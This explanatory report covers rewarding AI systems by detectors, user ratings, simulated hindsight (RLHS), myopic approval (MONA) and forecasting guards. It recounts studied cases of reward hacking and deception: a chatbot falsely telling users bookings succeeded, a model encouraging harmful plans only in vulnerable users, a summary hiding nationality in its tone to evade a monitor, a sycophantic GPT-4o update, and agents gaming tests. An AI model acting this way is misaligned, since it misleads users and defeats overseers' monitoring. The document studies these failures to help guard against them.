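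Exploit-based tests attack the code and observe the result. In FALCON, which Le and colleagues built, one model writes short scripts that call the new code with hostile input. A check then discards any script that replaces the code it is meant to attack or causes the damage itself. In a trial with coding agents, this check removed 11% of scripts. Rules scan the record of each run for signs of a successful attack, and a second model can judge unclear cases. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) plants a random secret on the target system and counts an attack as successful if it retrieves the secret. It also runs each attack on a secured and a vulnerable version of the same program, and keeps only attacks whose results differ between the two. A successful attack is firm evidence of a flaw, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker tried the wrong thing.

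Ordinary test suites catch only the problems their writers thought to test for, and writers seldom test for security. Test suites are also expensive to write, and Wu and colleagues decided that tests for all 24,000 of their training tasks would cost too much.

### Code that passes its tests and is still vulnerable

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call silent failures, where an agent's code runs and passes the available tests but has a security flaw. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, programs that coordinate one or more copies of a language model. Of the 1,030 usable results, 252 passed the tests but triggered either Bandit, a static analyser for Python, or a scoring rule that checks for user input near dangerous commands. Manual review confirmed 170 of these.

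| Category | Cases | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: a necessary protection is missing | 82 (48.2%) | The agent keeps a dangerous command from the original code (42 cases) |
| Introduction: the repair creates a new flaw | 52 (30.6%) | A vulnerability that the original code did not have (41) |
| Inadequacy: the protection is there but incomplete | 36 (21.2%) | A defence that an attacker can get around (36) |

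In one case of omission, the agent's task was to fix code that ran a system command built from user input. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the command unchanged. The tests passed because they used only harmless input.

Incomplete protections had the highest average exploitability score, 17.7 compared with 10.7 for omissions and 8.0 for new flaws. They may also be the hardest to notice, because a reviewer can see that the agent attempted a defence. Adding an AI reviewer did little to help. In the four frameworks that split the work between several agents, a reviewing agent saw the work and did not stop the flaw in 87 of the 115 confirmed failures.

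The 170 cases don't give a rate for agents in general. Bai and colleagues chose later tasks partly to find more examples of patterns they had already seen, and every framework used GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old. The count also leaves out any flaw that both automatic screens missed. But if the tests contain only harmless input, even a better model can pass all of them with the same dangerous command in place.

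### What happens when code models train on these scores

Wu and colleagues designed their reward to stop a model from earning points with empty or broken code. It gives 1 point for correct formatting, 2 if the scorer finds no vulnerability, and between −2 and 1 depending on how far the code's length differs from the original model's answer. It then adds a product:

$$r_{\text{vul}} \times r_{\text{len}} \times (1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

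Here $r_{\text{vul}}$ and $r_{\text{len}}$ are the vulnerability and length scores, and $r_{\text{ast}}$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the code's structure matches the original answer's. A secure version with the same length and structure gets 8 points, and an insecure one of normal length gets 2. An empty answer counts as secure but gets −3.

The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, averaged over two benchmarks, show the drawbacks of earlier methods. The last column counts safe answers, each weighted by how well it works.

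| Training | Safe | Functionality score | Safe and working |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% |
| SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |

The new method lost about one point of functionality, while the two older methods lost 17 to 20. Safety results also depended heavily on the benchmark. ProSec raised the share of safe answers by CodeLlama-7B, an older model, from 64% to 77% on CyberSecEval, but lowered it from 24% to 16% on CWEval. Some of that drop may come from broken code, but a developer who had used only CyberSecEval would have reported a large improvement in security.

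Le and colleagues trained two small models with the reward

$$(1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{func}} + \lambda\,r_{\text{sec}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

where $r_{\text{func}}$ is the share of tests passed and $r_{\text{sec}}$ comes from a security detector. They then measured how often each model's first answer both worked and was secure, using tests that had played no part in training:

| Source of the security reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
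|---|---|---|
| REAL, based on static analysis | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM, a learned scorer | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Average of REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| Average of FALCON and one of the others | 52.0% to 57.3% | 70.9% to 77.3% |

Every model's training reward went up. With REAL or SecCodePRM alone, the smaller model's results on the separate tests eventually declined while its reward was still rising.

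FALCON's training reward withholds the security points only if a rule detects a successful attack. It treats code as secure if the results are uncertain or there is no valid attack. Le and colleagues accept the resulting false negatives because repeated false alarms would push the model towards overcautious code that doesn't work.

A program can pass a security scan even if it doesn't work. In a pilot by Sijwali (2026), reported in *SecureCodeRL*, the security scanner Bandit found nothing wrong with any of the trained model's programs, but 40% of them weren't valid code and only 5% passed even one test. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) makes the reward more precise by applying it to individual pieces of code, which could reduce the problem of penalising a whole program for one bad line.

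### The overoptimisation curve

In the smaller model, the reward rises as the real result gets worse. This pattern is called overoptimisation, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure it carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimised against one of them, and checked the results with the gold model.

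One way to optimise is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, which grows as $n$ does. The gold score followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ reflects how useful the proxy is at first and $\beta$ how quickly its errors take over. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at $d = \alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the best choice is to pick from about 150 answers. Picking from 22,000 gives a result no better than picking from six, although the proxy score is much higher. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a similar curve, $R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$.

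The KL penalty made training stop earlier on the same curve without raising the peak. Stopping earlier helps only if the trainer knows roughly where the peak is.

### Whether anything delays it

Larger reward models and more data both help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified setting that the real improvement cannot exceed

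$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is how much answers vary in real quality, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Taking $p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only 38%. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons and proxies of three sizes, the square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

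Ensembles average several scorers, so an answer can't win by fooling just one. If $J$ scorers have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of the averaged error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

If the scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten scorers reduces the error variance by 45%, and no number of scorers can reduce it by more than half, because the rest comes from errors they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that this shared error can't be detected from the scores alone, because scorers that make the same mistake agree with one another. This fits Le and colleagues' results, in which averaging two existing detectors brought no improvement but adding evidence from running the code helped.

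Retraining the scorer on the policy's latest outputs also helps, but it does not fully prevent overoptimisation. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the cycle four times with small models. Overoptimisation decreased, especially when each new scorer trained on data from all rounds so far. For most methods, though, the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), likewise describes retraining as slowing the problem with diminishing returns.

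### A small average error can hide a large loss

Making the scorer very accurate before training starts may not prevent these problems. Suppose one example in 10,000 uses an unusual way of writing database commands that is always unsafe. The scorer gives these examples a harm score of 0 when it should be 1, and gives safe code 0.01 when it should be 0. Its average error is only about 0.01, but the unsafe style has the lowest harm score available, so a policy trained hard enough against the scorer will use that style every time.

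"The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions", a paper at the 2025 ICML machine learning conference, gives the general result. If the data rarely cover the actions of some bad policy, a scorer can have a low average error and still rate that policy as the best one. A KL penalty doesn't rule this out, because the scorer's error on a very rare answer can be large enough to outweigh the penalty while barely affecting the average. If the data include every possible action, a low enough average error does guarantee safety. But the error has to shrink in proportion to the frequency of the rarest action, which is practically zero among all the programs an assistant could write.

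Lukas acknowledges that this is a worst case. The proof shows that such a scorer can exist, but not that training is likely to produce one, and deep learning often does better than its worst case. In the experiments on code, Le and colleagues' smaller model got worse as its reward rose, but it did not end up writing only vulnerable code. The proof therefore gives little reason to expect disaster from any particular scorer, though it does show that accuracy on a test set doesn't guarantee that a scorer is safe to train against.

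### What late harms add

In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gold model labelled new answers immediately, so every round began with a corrected scorer. A trainer who relies on people to find vulnerabilities has to wait for labels. If the coding assistant's developer trains a new version every three months, about 11 rounds will pass before people find half of the first version's flaws. The first correction, after 90 days, would include about 12 known flaws. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

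The 12 are probably not typical either. If some flaws are easier to find than others, people find the easy ones first, and the scorer is likely to detect those already. The flaws that would correct its worst errors tend to be found last. A misinformation scorer trained on claims that fact-checkers have disproved has the same problem, because it has no examples of the false claims they haven't yet checked.

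Thorough audits can supply labels sooner, at extra expense. Exploit-based tests can too, because a successful attack reveals the harm on the day somebody writes the code. But Le and colleagues warn that reusing the same attacks throughout training may teach the policy to withstand only those attacks, so they also need to be replaced regularly.

### One detector for training and certification

Suppose a detector recognises 160 of the assistant's 200 flaws, and the developer uses it as a penalty until it finds only 8. At least two things could have happened:

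| | Flaws the detector finds | Flaws it misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| After, if the assistant learned to write safer code | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| After, if it learned to write flaws that the detector misses | 8 | 192 | 200 |

If the developer also uses this detector to certify the new version, the report shows a 95% reduction either way. The flaws the detector missed brought no penalty during training and don't appear in the certificate.

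Le and colleagues measured how far the two kinds of result can diverge. They had GPT-5.4 mini revise its code over five rounds with feedback from one detector at a time, and compared each detector's own verdict with CWEval's hidden tests:

| Detector giving the feedback | Gain by its own verdict | Gain on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| Model reading the code | 16.0 points | 0 |
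| Tests written by a model | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |

A developer who relied on the model judge would have reported a 16-point improvement that the hidden tests didn't show at all. CodeQL's small gain was real, so using one detector twice doesn't always mislead. The comparison may favour FALCON, since it runs the code, much as the hidden tests do.

Studies of AI-written code often use the same tools to guide the models and to check the results. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models repair their own programs and counted the warnings from CodeQL and Bandit before and after. Warnings fell by 42% when the models saw only another model's review, and by 57% when they also saw the two tools' warnings. The 42% figure is the fairer test, because the 57% figure partly measures how well a model can remove warnings it has seen.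 Between 15% and 22% of repairs also introduced a new kind of warning, a figure that leaves out any new flaws neither tool recognises. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) reports no identifiable weakness in 87.9% of 7,703 files credited to AI tools. This means that CodeQL raised no relevant alarm in those files, but CodeQL missed two-thirds of the flawed cases in Le and colleagues' test.

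A developer can keep a second detector out of training and use it only for certification. It needs to rely on a different kind of evidence, such as attacks or human audits, because two models trained on the same old vulnerabilities will probably miss the same new ones. The developer also has to use it sparingly, because retraining until a version passes means the second detector is helping to select the policy, and versions with flaws it can't detect are the most likely to pass.

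## Judging actions by predicted or simulated consequences

A detector judges the code itself, but many harms depend on what people do with a system's output. A false claim about a medicine does no damage if nobody acts on it, and bad shopping advice costs money only after a purchase. A trainer can instead judge an action by its consequences. An evaluator makes a foresight judgement by rating the action before knowing its consequences, and a hindsight judgement by rating it after seeing them, real or simulated.

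Waiting for real consequences delays feedback, so trainers have tried sources of feedback that are available sooner. These include users who rate an answer immediately, evaluators who see a simulated outcome, experts who approve each step in advance, and models that forecast how a task will turn out.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Users are the cheapest judges because they rate answers for free. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

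OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this, including how the model used memory and recent data. Together they weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. To see how adding a reward can do this, suppose (with invented numbers) that the main reward gives an honest answer 7 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If ratings make up a fifth of the total, the honest answer wins by 6.6 to 5.8. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6, although the main reward still scores the honest answer higher.

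The update looked good in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the trial users liked the model. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

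The trial was a weak check because, like the new reward, it relied on how users felt straight after reading an answer. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It caught the problem within days because flattery is visible in the text, but bad advice that sounds sensible could have lasted much longer.

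### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In some conversations, the chatbot tried to make a booking, such as a flight, but its booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In others, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and it learned to encourage them. The original model had almost never behaved like this, and the change took only a few rounds of training.

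In those tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then repeated the therapy test with only 2% of users open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from their background details and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else proper advice.

Rewarding user satisfaction makes it best to give harmful advice only to the users who like it. Suppose 2% of users like only harmful advice and the other 98% like only sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice pleases 98% of users, but giving each group the advice it likes pleases all of them. The trainer sees satisfaction rise by two percentage points, which looks like a small improvement.

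Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly, yet the model's scores on standard safety tests improved, which made the problem harder to see. Second, they had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This worked better in some cases, and the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings. But it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, so that the error never came up.

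The study had no real users and used conversations designed to reward manipulation. Later evidence from real conversations shows a similar but less dramatic pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of Claude in conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users rated these conversations favourably, at least in the short term. Ratings were lower where the distortion had affected users' values or actions, and those users often expressed regret. Users who had come to believe something false often seemed unaware of it, so a trainer could not detect the harm from their ratings.

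Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer an opt-in version of their chatbots trained for users' long-term well-being. They propose measuring outcomes such as regret and progress towards a person's goals. Companies seldom collect this information, because they would have to contact users again after days or weeks, and it is hard to tell from one answer weeks later which of many replies helped.

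### Simulated hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which aims to get the benefit of later ratings without the wait. A model simulates what happens after the conversation, and the evaluator sees the result before giving a rating.

The method rests on a difference between two estimates of how well things will turn out for the user. Let $s$ be the true state of the world, such as whether a television really has the 8K resolution that a shopper needs. Let $z$ be the shopper's state of mind after talking to the chatbot, and let $EU(s, z)$ be the benefit the shopper can expect, given both. It depends on $z$ because the shopper's beliefs affect what they buy. The foresight value is

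$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s, z)\right]$$

where $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is what the shopper believes about the world. The chatbot has just helped to form that belief, so it can raise the foresight value by making the shopper too optimistic. The hindsight value is

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\left[EU(s, z)\right]$$

where $P_W$ is what the simulator predicts about the world. The trainer leaves the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, so nothing the chatbot told the shopper can change that prediction.

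Suppose a television with 8K is worth 1 to the shopper, one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The chatbot falsely claims that a set has 8K, and the shopper becomes 95% sure of it and buys. The foresight value, based on the shopper's belief, is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If the simulator puts the chance of 8K at 10%, the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If the chatbot had honestly said that no set has 8K, the shopper would have bought nothing and both values would be 0. The lie therefore earns more reward than the honest answer when training uses foresight, but less when it uses hindsight.

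Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each case offered three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see these details, but the customer had to ask for them. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations. The researchers measured satisfaction, from −1 to 1, and true utility. Utility was −1 if the customer's choice failed to meet their need, 0 if they chose nothing, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price they paid.

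Under ordinary RLHF, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. In the shopping test with Llama-2-7B, the averages at the end were:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, with the chatbot's own small model as the simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

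The restaurant and course tests, which used a different small model, showed the same pattern. On a separate set of tests for false or invented statements, the model trained for the shop had an accuracy of 44% before training, 50% after hindsight training and 43% after ordinary RLHF.

The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of two trained chatbots. Each person was given a requirement that the item had to meet. They asked the chatbot questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement and could return it, and everyone gave a second rating.

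| | Ordinary RLHF | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss a large difference in real outcomes. It is weaker evidence about harms in general, because the study covered ten scenarios with pre-written answers, and the outcome was a simple fact about a product.

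### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate. Its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. They are right about the incentive, but a chatbot can still benefit from an error without changing it.

Suppose a simulator assumes that 90% of one brand's televisions have 8K, when only 10% do. A chatbot that steers everyone to that brand scores an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the simulation, but its real customers get an average of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Because training samples many answers and reinforces those that score well, the chatbot can learn to recommend the brand that the simulator overrates. This is overoptimisation again, with the simulator as the proxy. Random errors should mostly cancel out over many cases, but an error that always favours the same kind of action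 would not.

The small simulator in the table gives the claim some support. It predicted outcomes less accurately, but the chatbot trained with it still had positive utility. However, a shop with three options and eight features offers few errors to exploit, and code offers many more. If a model doesn't recognise a type of security flaw, it will simulate four years without incident for every program that contains it.

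A chatbot can also influence the predicted outcome through the simulated customer. Even if the trainer hides the conversation from the model that predicts the outcome, the customer still hears it and acts on it.

The simulation also has to run long enough to reach the harm. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees $N$ steps of consequences, the estimated difference between two policies is wrong by at most

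$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. This error shrinks as $N$ grows. With daily steps and a discount factor of 0.999, though, 30 days of hindsight still allow an error of up to 97% of the largest possible difference. Four years of hindsight reduce that to 23%. The proof concerns only what the evaluator sees, so errors in the simulation come on top.

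### Approval before the outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind take nearly the opposite approach. They propose MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), which never uses a late outcome to reward an earlier step. Training is short-sighted because each step receives only its own reward, but an overseer who thinks ahead supplies part of that reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the expected later rewards to each step's score. MONA replaces them with the overseer's approval:

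$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots \qquad \text{MONA: } r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $a_i$ is the action, $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer must not base this estimate on the action's actual consequences.

In the simplest of the three experiments, an agent in a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole for 1 point. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can then score with both boxes. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds this trick because it credits the blocking move with the points that come later. Under MONA, that move earns no immediate reward and the overseer doesn't rate it as useful, so the agent never learns it. When the researchers made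 the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent sometimes needed to look a few steps ahead to finish the task, but it learned the trick again if it looked too far ahead.

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote trivial tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

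In the last experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without using nationality. It had encoded nationality in the tone of the summary. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the summaries made a Welsh teacher's finances seem healthy and an English teacher's seem worrying. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the decisions changed. The MONA model scored about as well as was possible without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities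 made little difference to its decisions.

A system trained with MONA learns only from steps its overseer approves of, so it will not discover good strategies that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later called it brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, because the possible harm was still limited and developers could usually spot and correct the tricks it is meant to prevent.

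MONA also does not prevent bad actions that earn their reward in a single step, such as giving a flattering answer or writing code that simply returns the answers a test expects.

### Should late outcomes train a system?

Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Liang and colleagues about hindsight, and tested a version of it in the loan experiment. A frozen copy of the model, which training no longer changed, read each summary and made the loan decision, and the result of that decision became the approval for the summary. The model being trained again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy detected it. Freezing the copy did not remove the incentive to do this, because the copy still acted on what it read. RLHS has the same problem, because its simulated customer also acts on what it reads.

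The researchers therefore rank sources of approval by how little they depend on outcomes. The safest is an overseer who asks whether a step would help if they had to finish the task themselves. The second is an overseer who predicts how useful the step will be to the agent, and the main experiments used this kind. Simulated outcomes rank lower, and replaying the real outcome is no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. A more skilful forecaster isn't always safer. For example, if traders in a prediction market noticed the hidden nationality, they would correctly expect a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why.

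RLHS and MONA differ partly because they address different problems. RLHS deals with a single misleading answer, which MONA can't prevent. MONA deals with plans in which one step sets up a later one, which the RLHS experiments didn't test. The real conflict is over whether overseers can foresee the harm without seeing outcomes. MONA loses little by ignoring outcomes if they can. Otherwise, the outcome may be the only evidence of the harm, and MONA keeps it out of the reward.

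Suppose a coding assistant writes a login page with a flaw that leads to a break-in four years later. Under MONA, if the reviewer misses the flaw and approves the page, the break-in never lowers the reward for it. Simulated hindsight does no better unless the simulator recognises the flaw. Unlike rewards based on recorded harms, MONA gives the assistant no incentive to make its flaws hard to discover later, because later harms don't affect its reward. The assistant still gains by making flaws hard for the reviewer to see.

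Under MONA, overseers can study past break-ins to become better reviewers, as long as the reward doesn't depend on what the agent's own action led to. Neither set of experiments shows which approach is better for slow harms. Simulated hindsight seems more suitable where outcomes are easy to predict and the system has little chance to plan over several steps, while MONA seems more suitable where the system can affect how people will later judge it.

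### Guards that forecast harm

A person can't approve every step when an agent takes thousands, so some developers use a guard, a model that checks the agent's actions while it works and can block them. Most guards look only at what has already happened, but a forecasting guard also predicts what will happen next. For example, an agent might set up a graphics program that needs a certain driver, and later plan to update that driver for another job. The update looks harmless on its own, but it would break the graphics program.

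In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained such a guard, called VANGUARD. Language models generated the training tasks, acted as the agents and simulated the results of their actions. The researchers cut each run at important decisions. GPT-5.5 then labelled the part before the cut as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, and summarised what happened after it. This produced 75,180 examples.

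The guard learns two jobs together. It reads the first part of a run and writes several forecasts of the rest. For each forecast, it then gives several verdicts on whether the run is safe. A verdict earns a reward mainly for matching the label. A forecast $S_k$ earns

$$r_k = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Sim}(S_k, s) + \lambda\,u_k$$

where $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how closely it matches the summary $s$ of what really followed, and $u_k$ is the average reward of the verdicts based on it. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a forecast that scores 0.8 for similarity but leads to the right verdict only half the time earns 0.65. One that scores 0.6 and always leads to the right verdict earns 0.8. The guard therefore learns to forecast the events that matter for safety, even if it gets other details wrong.

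The researchers compared VANGUARD with six other guards on four sets of tests. The table shows how often a run ended in the unsafe result:

| Test set | No guard | Average of six other guards | VANGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 16.6% | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 29.3% | 16.5% | 6.8% |
| AgentLAB | 28.8% | 18.0% | 8.8% |
| LPS-Bench | 84.2% | 48.5% | 7.5% |
| Mean | 39.7% | 23.0% | 7.1% |

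The best of the other guards averaged 16.0%. Most of VANGUARD's lead comes from LPS-Bench, which tests whether agents notice risks while planning long tasks. AgentDojo was the only set that also measured performance on harmless tasks, and agents completed 68% of them both with VANGUARD and with no guard.

Including forecasting in the training lowered the average rate of unsafe results on three of the test sets from 14.9% to 7.2%. Giving the guard the true future lowered it further, to 5.2%. But the guard needed to see most of a run to do well. When it saw only the first quarter, the rate was 28.0%, and on LPS-Bench one of the ordinary guards did better.

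In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built an earlier guard that needs no special training. It asks a general language model to predict an action's immediate effect on the screen and its longer-term effect on the task, then to list any safety rules the action would break. If the risk is too high, the agent gets an explanation and has to revise its plan. The share of tasks in which an agent kept to the rules rose from 87.0% to 99.0% on one test set and from 54.8% to 97.6% on another.

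On the tasks that Chen and colleagues classed as long-term risks, such as storing passwords unprotected, compliance rose from 93.2% without the guard to 100% with it. This is weak evidence of foresight, because 93.2% matches only three violations in 44 tasks. Adding a general safety warning to the agent's instructions also produced 100% compliance, although the agent then completed hardly any tasks.

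Neither result shows that a model can foresee harm over months. A language model wrote JANUS's labels, and another judged whether SafePred's agents followed the rules, so the scores partly measure agreement between models. The harms also fall within a single task, so no test tracked, for example, whether a stored password was later stolen.

### How much of the safety comes from the forecast

A newer study, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether such guards work because of their forecasts. It used general language models as forecasters, with a prediction method taken from SafePred, and did not test VANGUARD itself. In office-style computer tasks, a guard that could block actions improved the safety scores of all four agents tested, but it required processing 6.3 times as much text and usually reduced how much work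 the agents did. In simulated household tasks, it made one agent clearly safer and others slightly or clearly worse.

The forecasts were often poor. Because most steps are safe, models could be right about most of them and still miss many of the dangerous ones. Several models caught far fewer risks when they had to predict beyond the next step.

The researchers then replaced the forecasts with other text. These are the scores, out of 100, for one agent on the office tasks:

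| What the agent received | Safety | Work completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Real forecasts | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecasts | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results of trying the action in a separate copy of the system | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Reversed forecasts gave the highest safety score, apparently because the agent did very little and so broke few rules. Real forecasts did help the agent keep working safely, but much of the safety gain seems to come from interrupting the agent, whatever the forecast contains. Even accurate results from a trial run didn't prevent later violations. Similarly, in SMB Bench, agents identified the cause of their lost orders and then failed to act on it.

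### How each judge can mislead an overseer

Immediate ratings can hide a serious harm completely, as they did in the shopping study. Reading conversations helps only if the overseer reads enough of them. If a model manipulates 2% of its users, there is a 36% chance that a random sample of 50 conversations will include none with a manipulated user.

A simulator can share the blind spots of the system it evaluates, especially if both come from the same model. Every simulated future may then look safe while the flaws that the simulator can't recognise remain. A developer runs the same risk by using one detector both to train and to certify a system.

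With MONA, the record shows that an overseer approved of the steps the system learned to take. This is reassurance that the system didn't learn plans the overseer would have recognised as dangerous. It provides no evidence about harms the overseer couldn't foresee, and the system still has an incentive to make each step look better than it is.

When a guard blocks an action because it forecasts harm, nobody learns whether the forecast was right, just as a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Nobody can tell from the guard's record whether most of the blocked actions were dangerous or most were safe. A developer can test some forecasts by running a random sample of blocked actions in an isolated copy of the system. This can check within minutes whether an action deletes files, but not whether it would lead to a break-in four years from now.

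## Labelling past actions after the harm is known

A developer who failed to foresee a harm can still correct the record once somebody finds it. Suppose that in May 2030 a customer reports that strangers can read private files through an upload page, which the coding assistant wrote in March 2026. Investigators look for the change that opened the hole. The trainer switches that change's label from harmless to harmful, searches for other changes with the same mistake, and retrains the model on the corrected data. This is retrospective labelling, and each step depends on records that somebody had to start keeping years earlier:

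| Step | What the developer must have logged |
|---|---|
| Somebody reports a harm | When and how they found it, which versions it affects, and how to reproduce it |
| Investigators find the action | The project's full history, with a lasting mark on every change the assistant wrote |
| The trainer changes the label | The old label, the new label, the date and the evidence |
| The trainer searches for similar actions | The code as it stood at the time, and every search, including those that found nothing |
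| The developer retrains | Which records and labels each version of the model trained on |

The credits that identify AI-written changes can be lost or misread. When a project's maintainers combine several commits into one, the line crediting an AI tool may disappear. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched for these credits in commits cited by GitHub's security advisories, which are public notices of vulnerabilities. They discarded 29 of 498 matches because two human contributors were called Devin, which is also the name of a coding agent.

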